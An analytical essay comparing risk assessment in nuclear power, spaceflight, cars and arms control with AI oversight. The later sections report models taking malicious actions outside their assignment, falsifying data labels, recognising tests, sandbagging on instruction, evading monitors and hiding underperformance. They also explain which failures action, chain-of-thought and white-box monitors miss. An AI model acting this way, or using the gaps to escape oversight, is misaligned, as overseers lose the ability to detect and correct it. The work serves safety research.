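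The first modern, full-scale risk assessment of nuclear power, the Reactor Safety Study, predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had accumulated about 15,000 years of operation and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one in 5,000 years, or four times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the gap to causes outside the model. Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room had inadequate diagnostic equipment, and Chernobyl resulted from human errors of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover. Only Fukushima came from a known risk, and one accident in 15,000 years is close to the prediction.

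The Space Shuttle's risk can be estimated in hindsight with or without what NASA learned from the Challenger and Columbia disasters. Comparing the two estimates shows that, just before the Challenger flight, the risk of losing the crew was about five times what a detailed assessment of the known risks would have predicted. For the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz launchers, which were developed in a great hurry, the ratio was about ten. The American Delta rocket had almost no excess risk, because its designers had started from an older rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

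These ratios are rough. The reactor ratio is based on only three accidents, two of them outside the United States, whereas the Reactor Safety Study made its prediction for American reactors. The Shuttle figure depends on a model built after the event. But estimates in these mature, heavily studied industries were still off by a factor of roughly three to ten, so an assessment with no allowance for missing risks would probably be too optimistic.

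### Driving scenarios that nobody has listed

A car with automated braking can cause a crash even when every component works properly, for example if its radar mistakes a drinks can for an obstacle. ISO 21448 is the car industry's standard for this problem, known as the safety of the intended functionality. It began as a specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019). The full standard that replaced it, ISO (2022), extends to every level of driving automation and covers shortcomings in AI-based algorithms.

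The 2019 text divides driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers can test known hazardous scenarios directly, then improve the car or restrict where it may operate. They can't write a test for a hazardous scenario nobody has thought of, but the assessment still includes such scenarios. The developer must reduce them as far as it can with acceptable effort and argue that the remaining chance of meeting one is low enough.

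The evidence for that argument comes from searching widely, with long road tests, fleets of test cars, randomised inputs and rare combinations of conditions. When a test reveals a new hazard, the engineers add it to the known scenarios and work on it. The developer also sets a target in advance, such as a minimum length of test driving with a maximum number of failures of each type.

The developer can then use statistics to put an upper limit on a risk without knowing its cause. If test cars drive for a million hours without a hazardous event, and events occur independently at a constant rate, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about three per million hours. The result holds only if the test driving resembles real driving, and the 2019 text requires a reason for thinking that it does. It also holds only if somebody would notice a hazardous event, as they would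 if a car braked suddenly on an empty road.

In one of ISO's worked examples, the developer of an emergency braking system limits how hard or how long the car can brake, to make a rear-end collision less severe if the system brakes by mistake. The limit works whether the false alarm comes from a manhole cover, which the engineers already know about, or from an object they have never considered.

ISO 21448 also excludes cyber attacks and deliberate abuse of a car's features, and it leaves electronic faults to an older standard, ISO 26262. But it includes a table showing which other standards cover which causes of harm, including one for cyber attacks. It does not exclude any cause of harm for being hard to detect.

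### Why the numbers don't transfer to AI

An engineer can calculate the effect of a hidden valve fault because many similar valves have failed before. Drouin and colleagues describe estimating a failure rate by counting failures in a population of similar components over a given period. Such data are often scarce, even in nuclear plants, and their guidance cites digital instrumentation and controls as an example of technology whose failure modes engineers may not fully understand.

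AI developers usually have much less evidence. They may replace a model within months, before it has much of a record. A thousand copies of one model also share the same learned parameters and may all fail on the same input, unlike a thousand separately manufactured valves. Coverage is just as hard to estimate as the failure rate. A developer can plant known examples of misbehaviour and count how many a monitor catches, but the result applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour it thought to plant.

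The hardware formulas also assume that faults don't respond to the tests. Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* lists among its assumptions that times to failure are exponentially distributed, which means the failure rate is constant. Improving a valve's diagnostics doesn't change how the valve sticks, but training a model against a monitor can change how the model misbehaves, so a coverage figure of 90 per cent measured before training may be wrong afterwards.

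Launch failures are also easier to notice than some failures in AI models. Benjamin and colleagues found that the risk of losing a launch vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers removed each unexpected cause as soon as it appeared. But if a model quietly underperforms on safety evaluations, the developer may run thousands of them without discovering anything to correct, and would then have no reason to reduce its allowance for unknown risks.

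For these reasons, a developer can't take a factor of 60 from a valve or a factor of five from the Shuttle and apply it to a coding agent. The developer may have no credible figure for an unobservable failure, but can still keep the failure in the assessment with a wide range or a worst-case assumption, as nuclear analysts do with a known risk they haven't modelled. Deleting the entry affects the total in the same way as setting the risk to zero, and a developer needs as much evidence for zero as for any other figure.

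## Arms-control limits set by what inspectors can verify

Engineers allow for hidden faults in their calculations, but arms-control negotiators have sometimes left an activity out of a treaty because nobody could verify a ban on it. A narrow treaty doesn't have to mean a narrow view of the danger, since a government can sign a ban on what it can check and still spy on and prepare for the rest. The results have varied a lot, depending on how the parties handled the activities they left out.

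### Nuclear tests underground

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground explosions as long as they didn't spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, which includes a history of the talks, describes these three environments as the ones both sides agreed they could already police.

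Underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, especially when the tremor was below about magnitude 4.75. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union replied that each country's own instruments were enough and that more than a few visits would amount to spying. The annual numbers of inspections each side would accept come from a chronology in *Time* magazine and the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

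| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 4 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | 7 | 0 |

The December figures came from informal conversations without an interpreter. The Soviets thought that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four inspections, while Dean maintained that he had suggested eight to ten. By February the two sides were only four or five inspections apart. According to its official history (1968), the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency judged in 1965 that, with better detection techniques, three inspections a year would be as effective as the seven the United States had demanded in 1963. But by then the Soviet Union was refusing to accept any inspections.

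The argument for the narrow treaty is that the parties could agree on it and check it. They had failed for eight years to agree on a wider ban, and they negotiated this one in ten days. Western governments also believed that unverified pledges would mislead the public with "illusions of secure progress toward disarmament". This is a good argument, because a wide ban that nobody can check may create more false confidence than a narrow one that works. The negotiators presented the narrow ban as only part of the solution, and the treaty commits the parties to seeking a ban on all test explosions, including those underground.

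The negotiators widened the ban to include peaceful nuclear explosions in the three environments because, as Acting Secretary of State George Ball explained, these were difficult to distinguish from weapons tests.

After 1963, the three original parties kept testing underground. The yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* add up to 591 American, Soviet and British tests by the end of 1963 and 1,199 afterwards. None of the later tests was atmospheric, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions* (1997). The Soviet Union conducted 78 atmospheric tests and one underground test in 1962, then nine underground tests in 1964 and 14 in 1965. The United States had already moved most of its testing underground by 1962, so the treaty probably explains less of the American shift than of the Soviet one. Still, in August 1963, the month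 of the signing, American officials began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests.

The treaty therefore did little to stop weapons development, but it prevented most of the fallout from these three countries' tests, since a contained underground explosion releases very little. Some underground tests leaked, and France and China, which never signed, kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

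American officials then argued about how much the undetected tests mattered. In 1965 the arms-control agency proposed a ban on all tests above magnitude 4.5 without inspections, pointing out that, like the 1963 treaty, this would ban whatever the United States could detect unilaterally. It also proposed a ban on all tests, arguing that any tests the Soviets hid would normally be small and unlikely to affect the strategic balance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought small secret tests could produce significant results and shift the balance towards the Soviet Union. They added that a few inspections wouldn't help much, since nobody would ask to inspect the site of a test that had gone unnoticed.

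Both sides accepted that some tests would escape detection, and they rightly argued about how much damage those tests could do. The agency was trying to set an upper bound on the harm from undetected tests, much as a nuclear analyst must before screening out a hazard. The United Nations did not adopt a treaty against all nuclear explosions until 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has still not entered into force. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Nikitin, 2016) describes the treaty's history.

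### Missiles with several warheads

The 1972 Interim Agreement, one of two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States could have 1,054 launchers on land and up to 710 on submarines, and the Soviet Union 1,618 and up to 950, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Each side had to check the other with its own "national technical means", such as satellites, which can photograph a silo but can't show how many warheads are inside the missile. The agreement didn't limit warheads. The U.S. Department of State (1972) acknowledged this, describing the agreement to the president as "limited in scope and time".

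The first missiles carried one warhead each. By 1972 the United States had developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) cites a White House letter of June 1972 that listed about 5,900 warheads for the 1,710 permitted American missiles, or roughly three and a half each. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Some American intelligence projections put the Soviet total at up to 14,000 by the mid-1980s, or nearly nine for each permitted land-based launcher.

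Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had warned of this in the summer of 1969, saying that if an agreement leaves some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". *SALT II*, the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, also says that the arms race got worse because the agreement did not limit MIRVs and permitted modernisation.

Verification was less clearly the reason for leaving MIRVs out. A declassified American paper in the National Security Archive concluded that adequately verifying a ban on deploying them would require highly intrusive inspection of warheads, which the Soviets would almost certainly refuse. But the paper also considered a related ban that would be easier to monitor. A ban on flight tests was an obvious candidate, because a missile flight is hard to hide and a military is unlikely to trust a weapon it has never flown. Time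 reported before the talks began that Smith wanted a test ban to be the first item of business.

Kieninger puts most of the blame on President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger, who wanted MIRVs to regain nuclear superiority and underestimated how soon the Soviets would have their own. A member of the American delegation told the broadcaster WGBH that Washington refused to let the delegation add a ban on producing MIRVs, and that the American proposal was plainly unacceptable to the Soviets without one. He also said that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have agreed to a test ban, though he accepted that Kissinger sincerely thought otherwise. A Nixon administration official, however, wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the decision to proceed came from President Johnson. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* blames a year's delay in opening the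 talks, during which the United States successfully tested MIRVs.

The agreement's scope therefore allowed the growth in warheads, but the two governments chose to build them, and at least one had wanted to before the talks started. A proposal to exclude an activity on verification grounds deserves extra suspicion when the party making it also benefits from that activity.

A partial limit works best when the harm comes mainly from the part that inspectors can check. The test ban reduced fallout by ending atmospheric tests, even though testing continued underground. The launcher limit did much less to reduce the damage from a nuclear attack, because each launcher could now deliver more warheads.

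### Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA says that until the early 1990s, safeguards focused mainly on the material and activities that each country declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, which had a full safeguards agreement, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Hirsch (2004) says the programme was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected.

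Iraq had done some of this work at sites the IAEA was already inspecting, in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited. The US laboratory history *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* reports that people at the time mainly blamed the safeguards system itself, although the IAEA could also have applied it better. In AI oversight terms, much of Iraq's programme was an unmonitored failure, because there was evidence next door but the inspectors' routine didn't take them there.

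The old safeguards were reasonably good at the narrower job of checking declared material. Iraq had also started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel, with a deadline of April 1991. An IAEA report judged that this would have been a "readily detectable violation". The inspectors could have reported accurately on the declared fuel while knowing almost nothing about whether Iraq was building a bomb.

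The IAEA responded by checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct. If a country declares ten kilograms of uranium, inspectors can confirm that the declaration is correct by weighing the uranium. To confirm that it is complete, they need evidence that the country has no other uranium, and they may not know where to look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) compares this with a financial audit, in which a company's listed accounts may be accurate while others are missing from the list.

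According to a document published by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA already had the authority under existing agreements to check whether a country's declaration was complete, but it had few tools to do so. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for a further agreement with each country. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* says that a country must make a wider declaration that identifies its nuclear potential, and that the IAEA can question whether the declaration is complete and, if needed, visit a much broader range of locations. The IAEA says that when both agreements are fully in force, it can draw conclusions about declared material and about the absence of undeclared material.

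Inspectors still can't search every building in a country, so their conclusion about undeclared material is necessarily less certain than their conclusion about declared material. But the Additional Protocol changed what they look for. The IAEA decided it had to investigate undeclared activity and asked governments for the access it needed.

### Limits on AI training

Researchers who propose international limits on AI training face the same choice about hidden activity. Ideally, an agreement would restrict dangerous development, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this too difficult to discuss while AI safety is so poorly understood. They use the amount of computing in a model's initial training as a substitute, because inspectors have a better chance of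 checking it. A model trained below the limit could still be dangerous, so some of the risk would remain even if everyone complied with the agreement.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals, seven of them from 2025. They rely on controlling specialised AI chips. At a known data centre, inspectors and tamper-proof cameras could watch the chips, instruments could measure power use and network traffic, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to check whether the results match. Governments would use satellites, electricity records, informants and whistleblowers to find unknown data centres.

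Large computing clusters are fairly easy to find from the air because they need unusual cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, equivalent to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier found every such site in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single study and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

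How much the missed sites matter depends on the limit. Three of the proposals would prohibit training above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ arithmetic operations respectively, and a fourth also sets its limit at 10²⁷. The times below assume each H100 averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak speed.

| Size of site (H100 equivalents) | How it looks from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
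|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, odd for the building's size | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |

A site that satellites would probably miss could break a limit of 10²⁴ within a month. Breaking a limit of 10²⁷ there would take far too long to be worth trying, but the agreement would then permit much larger training runs. Negotiators could therefore make the agreement look almost perfectly verifiable by raising the limit, without making any of the newly permitted models safer.

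These estimates also assume that nobody is deliberately hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that governments can't rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents. They cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that governments could trace many of the rest, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for. Epoch had located the data centres for only 15 per cent of the total, which means that many chips with known owners are in unknown locations.

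The proposed agreements mostly don't exempt activity that inspectors can't see. The strictest, which Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, far below what a satellite could identify. The proposals are designed to make secret training difficult at an earlier stage. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips and the equipment they depend on, so inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If this worked, a hidden cluster could use only chips acquired before the agreement, and governments would need to search for those mainly when the agreement began.

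However, two of the eight proposals contain none of the measures that Koopmanschap and Barten list for finding hidden capacity, and overall the proposals focus more on monitoring known sites. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if inspectors can't find hidden facilities, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". The IAEA was in roughly this position in Iraq, and an AI company that monitors only its logged runs has a similar problem.

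The gap may also widen as algorithms improve and developers need less computing to produce a dangerous model. The limit would then have to fall, and smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten respond by estimating the size of site at which each detection method stops working, so that negotiators can see where an agreement would fail first. They leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis and say that further research should establish whether those chips could be used to break an agreement. They also expect a given amount of training to become easier to run on consumer chips and scattered hardware, so this research is needed soon.

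## Which AI failures each oversight method can observe

An inspector checking limits on AI training may struggle even to find the data centre. A developer overseeing its own model has far better access, because it can record every command the model issues, read the model's written reasoning and measure its internal activity. But each of these sources of evidence misses some failures, and a few failures may leave no recognisable trace in any of them.

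### What the main methods read

Developers mostly oversee models by monitoring their actions and chains of thought, and by evaluating them before deployment. They are also starting to use white-box methods, which examine a model's internal activations.

| Method | What it reads | What it produces | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action monitoring | Requests, replies, commands and their results | A flag, or a blocked action | Harmful work that looks like ordinary work |
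| Chain-of-thought monitoring | The model's written reasoning, often with its actions | A flag, often with a type and severity | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Behaviour on test tasks | A score or failure rate | Behaviour that the tests don't provoke |
| White-box methods | Internal activations | A score for a particular property, or a lead for an auditor | Properties that nobody has learned to recognise |

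Action monitoring works best on acts that look bad whatever the motive. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), many highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing any reasoning. Action monitoring works less well when an act could have an innocent explanation, such as doing poor work on AI safety research. Taylor therefore describes it as a minimum for oversight that isn't sufficient on its own.

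Which failures a monitor can detect also depends on how much it reads at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that some signals drift over time, emerge only in aggregate or are spread across the parts of a system. A monitor that reviews one coding session at a time could miss such signals, including the coding agent's small shortfalls.

Some monitors can block an action before it causes harm. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside a restricted environment and blocks those it judges unsafe. Other monitors only read the record afterwards. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* (miclchen) describes the system that OpenAI used for its internal coding agents in March 2026. Another OpenAI model read each whole session, including the chain of thought, within 30 minutes of its end. It sorted any problems by type and severity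 and escalated them for review. Less than 0.1 per cent of the traffic was not monitored, and most of that came from bespoke or local setups like the unlogged runs in the coding-agent example. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI extended monitoring to all internal use of its Astra model with tools, including training runs and evaluations.

The chain of thought can help a monitor distinguish identical actions with different motives. Korbak and colleagues add that it can reveal a problem before the model does anything wrong, for example when a model pretends to have goals that its developers would approve of. It can also expose a faulty evaluation if the model writes that it remembers the answer or thinks someone is testing it.

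Testers in a pre-deployment evaluation can construct a dangerous situation instead of waiting for one, but the result depends heavily on the situation they choose. OpenAI gave Astra extremely difficult hacking exercises with a decoy target it wasn't supposed to attack, and Astra never attacked the decoy. UK AISI put the same model in a different simulation, where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the real-world rate could be quite different. Still, the decoy test alone would have given no sign of this behaviour.

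Rare failures are also easy to miss. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. If the true rate was 0.17 per cent, a test of 100 runs would have had about an 84 per cent chance of finding no falsified labels.

Models also increasingly recognise evaluations. In about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated. The true figure could be higher, because the count covers only awareness that Astra put into words. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

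The simplest white-box method is a linear probe, a small classifier that developers train on activations from known examples of some property and then apply to new activations. Taylor reports that developers are beginning to use probes in production, while more advanced techniques remain experimental. In his personal view, auditors can usually find a hidden goal that researchers have deliberately built into a model, provided the model is aware of it. A goal that emerged by accident may be harder to find. Further training might also change how a model represents the concepts a probe detects, and he wants researchers to measure how much.

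### The UK study of how oversight may degrade

In a study published in May 2026, Taylor and his colleagues at UK AISI examined how long these methods will keep working. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-governmental organisations and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. For example, models might learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them, or developers might let models store memories as numbers that people can't read.

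Taylor and his co-authors rated each pathway for likelihood and severity. Likelihood is the chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. They rated it on the probability scale used by British intelligence analysts, in which "likely" means 55 to 75 per cent. Severity has four levels, and at the highest the problem would substantially compromise a source of oversight and leave no clear fallback.

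These ratings measure damage to oversight, which could be extremely high even if no model misbehaved, so they are not ratings of danger. They are the authors' judgements, and they don't cover systems that far exceed human abilities. The likelihoods can't simply be multiplied together, because one change in how developers build models could cause several problems at once.

The overall finding is that current oversight is likely to degrade unless developers intervene, and that newer methods aren't mature enough to replace it. Taylor summarises both the literature and expert opinion as supporting the view that its foundations are likely to erode. But the experts disagreed on several points that affect which failures will remain detectable. UK AISI gives four main examples:

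- Whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will replace those that reason in text. If they do, one of the strongest current sources of oversight disappears.
- Whether monitoring actions, together with safeguards such as blocking or reversing suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm. If so, losing the chain of thought would matter less. If not, developers need better evidence before deployment that the model itself is aligned.
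- Whether a model's behaviour in artificial temptations, such as the decoy test, says much about its behaviour in real use.
- Whether a model trained to be honest or to explain its reasoning will still do so outside training.

Taylor recommends that developers state which properties of a model their safety claims rely on, and forecast whether those properties will last. The possibility that they may not last is a problem for threat models limited to detectable failures, because a failure would drop out of scope just when the developer lost its best means of detecting it.

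### Monitorability measurements for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published detailed measurements when it released Astra in September 2026. In its standard tests, OpenAI sets Astra a task and then asks a monitor, which is another AI model, a question about Astra's behaviour. OpenAI checks the answer against a known result. In some tests, OpenAI plants a hint and asks the monitor whether it influenced Astra's answer. In others, OpenAI asks which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether Astra cheated on a coding task. The monitor may see only Astra's reasoning, only its actions, or both.

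The score, g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, so a developer can't get a good score just by making the monitor flag more cases.

At most reasoning lengths, Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor given both reasoning and actions also did worse on Astra than on Sol. A monitor given only actions did better on Astra, although OpenAI thinks part of that gain came from quirks of the tests.

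Most of the decline came from Astra more often producing a very short chain of thought or none at all. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, but it didn't close in two tests, one involving health questions and the other destructive actions. In both, a deliberate change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained a plausible rationale that made the influence hard to detect.

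OpenAI and UK AISI also measured abilities that could make a model harder to monitor.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows such instructions (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it can solve half the time without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

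A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The instructions in the first two rows are mostly harmless, such as using only lower-case letters. OpenAI treats a model's ability to control the style of its reasoning as an early warning, because the model may also be able to control what the reasoning reveals. UK AISI cautioned that the maths result could be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. UK AISI didn't directly test whether Astra escapes monitors, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

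UK AISI also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style, with more unclear phrases. Users see summaries of the reasoning, but up to 80 per cent of these were missing on long simulated hacking tasks, so an outside monitor that relied on them would often have had nothing to read.

Training a model against a monitor can damage monitorability, but OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought. Astra's control over its reasoning still increased during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its results, and the increase was correlated with its ability to do without written reasoning. A developer may therefore lose monitorability simply by making a model more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the results show the importance of auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

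The decline also makes some of OpenAI's good news harder to interpret. The company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models and used a monitor to flag serious misbehaviour, such as extracting a service's secret credential to read messages without permission. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour from the chain of thought, so some of the difference may come from weaker detection. Weaker detection would explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught less than half as large a share of Astra's serious misbehaviour as of Sol's. That seems like a large gap, and Astra also improved on tests of its actions. In the decoy test, Sol attacked the decoy 55.4 per cent of the time at the highest reasoning setting. Astra probably misbehaves less than Sol, but the flags alone don't show how much less.

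### The case for a narrow scope

One argument for restricting a threat model to detectable failures is that developers can only test a monitor on failures they can define and collect examples of. OpenAI doesn't report a monitorability score for a test of misbehaviour with fewer than three positive cases, because the result would be unreliable. An entry such as "unknown harmful behaviour" supplies no cases, so nobody can measure how well the monitor handles it or tell whether a new version is better. If the threat model lists specific, detectable failures, engineers can work on improving the monitor's performance on them and outsiders can check the results.

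This would be a poor reason to leave out the worst harms. The narrow scope therefore needs a second argument, that the worst harms are the ones a monitor is most likely to see. Korbak and colleagues provide a basis for that argument, although they don't use it to argue for a narrow scope.

Almost all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which passes each token through a fixed series of layers. Within a single token, information can move only from earlier layers to later ones. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write an intermediate result in its chain of thought, which serves as working memory, and read it back in at the first layer. Because models learn from human writing, people can usually understand the chain of thought.

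Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model needs to write down from reasoning that it only tends to write down. A person multiplying two eight-digit numbers probably needs paper, while someone adding up three prices may write them down out of habit. A model might stop writing out easy reasoning because it learns that someone is monitoring it, or because its training penalises length. But if it needs to write the reasoning down, it can't stop unless it finds another way to do the task.

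If a model needs long planning to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack or secretly copy itself out of its developer's computers, it would have to write some of that planning where a monitor could read it. A threat model restricted to detectable failures would then mostly leave out simpler, less serious failures, and the developer could concentrate on catastrophes.

The Astra results provide some support for this. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, especially at hiding deliberate underperformance. But OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could conceal its reasoning on tasks it can do only by writing that reasoning down. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little or no written reasoning.

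### Where the case breaks down

The testing argument gives a good reason to state failures precisely, but a precisely stated failure may still be undetectable. Testers who plant a failure know it happened even if the monitor misses it. OpenAI asked Astra and Sol to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities, and their accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor flagged almost none of this, even when the instructions said nothing about monitoring. A monitor designed to look for underperformance caught nearly all of it in Sol, so the general monitor missed evidence that was available in that model. If OpenAI had left underperformance out of its threat model because its production monitor couldn't detect it, the company would have had less reason to run the test.

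The argument from necessary reasoning has more serious problems. It works best for a model that plans to do harm, but a model can also do harm by mistake. Suppose the coding agent deletes a live database after mistaking it for a disposable copy. Its reasoning may be long, honest and easy to read, and show no bad intent. The monitor could catch the error only if it had information about which database was live. Similarly, in the health questions, something in the question can influence a model's answer without appearing in its explanation.

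Some serious harms don't need much reasoning. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and expect that a growing number of dangerous actions will need little of it as people trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. An agent with access to a live database can delete it with one short command. The damage an agent can do without planning depends on the permissions the company deploying it grants, as well as on its intelligence.

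The set of tasks that need written reasoning is also shrinking. If UK AISI's estimate is right, Astra can solve maths problems more than eight times as long as those Sol could solve, when neither model writes anything down. Nobody has shown that the ability to plan a cyberattack grows at the same rate. But a developer that relied on models needing written reasoning to cause harm would have to measure again, for every model, how much it can do without writing, for the kinds of harm that concern the developer.

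Some researchers are building models that can reason at length in their internal state without turning that reasoning into text. Such a model could plan for any length of time without producing anything for a chain-of-thought monitor to read. The experts in Taylor's study disagree about whether these designs will become dominant, so excluding them from a threat model that has to last several years is a poor choice.

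Even when a model must write its reasoning down, monitoring can still fail, as the experiments on necessary reasoning found.

The case for a narrow scope justifies a useful claim about chain-of-thought monitoring. A developer might claim that its monitor catches a stated share of certain planned attacks by a particular model, where that model has been shown to need written reasoning to carry them out. The developer can test this claim and withdraw it when the model changes. But the claim doesn't cover the risk from mistakes, simple harmful acts or reasoning outside text, so the developer can't use it to decide what belongs in the risk assessment for the whole system.

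### What a silent monitor shows

Suppose a developer believes there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a serious failure. It runs a monitor that catches 90 per cent of observable failures and never gives a false alarm. If the monitor raises no alarm, how likely should the developer now think a serious failure is?

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models in this position have a serious failure. If all the failures are observable, the monitor flags 90 of them. It doesn't flag the other 10 or the 900 models without one, so 10 of the 910 unflagged models have a serious failure. A model's probability of having a serious failure therefore falls from 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent if the monitor doesn't flag it.

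Now suppose that half of the failures are unobservable to this monitor. It catches 45 of the 50 observable failures and misses the other 5, along with all 50 unobservable ones, so 55 of the 955 cases it does not flag are failures. The probability of failure in a case it does not flag has fallen only to 5.8 per cent.

In general, if p is the prior probability of failure, c is the share of observable failures that the monitor catches and u is the share of failures that are unobservable, the probability of failure after silence is

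p × [1 − c(1 − u)] ÷ [1 − p × c(1 − u)].

The table uses the same 10 per cent prior.

| Share of failures that are unobservable | After silence, monitor catches 90% of the rest | After silence, monitor catches all of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 0% |
| A quarter | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Half | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Three quarters | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If half the failures are unobservable, even a perfect monitor for the other half only reduces the probability from 5.8 to 5.3 per cent. Further months without an alert might rule out the observable failures, but the probability would still level off at 5.3 per cent, because unobservable failures never trigger an alert.

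The developer's choice of scope changes the risk it reports. If its threat model includes only observable failures, it counts the 5 that the monitor missed and ignores the other 50. It can then correctly report that the chance of an in-scope failure is 5 in 955, or about 0.5 per cent. The chance that the model has any serious failure, in scope or not, is 55 in 955, or about 5.8 per cent.

Real monitors give false alarms, which makes their silence slightly weaker evidence that a model is sound. If the monitor wrongly flagged 10 per cent of sound models, the 5.8 per cent would become 6.4 per cent. The share of unobservable failures has a much larger effect and is harder to estimate, since the monitor's records contain no sign of them. Planting failures can show that the monitor misses a certain kind, but not how common that kind is in real models.

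Adding a second method that uses a different signal would help more than improving the first. Suppose a white-box method made half of the unobservable failures observable and caught 90 per cent of those. If neither method then flagged anything, the probability would fall to 3.5 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent if the developer only perfected its existing monitor. This assumes that the second method still works where the first fails. Taylor lists this as an open question, because different monitoring methods may fail or degrade for the same reasons.

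## How AI developers choose the risks their frameworks track

A developer has to decide which dangers are worth looking for before it can add a second oversight method. The leading AI companies make much of that decision in safety frameworks, published policies that list the dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives explicit criteria for choosing risks, one of which is that OpenAI can measure them.

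### What OpenAI tracks

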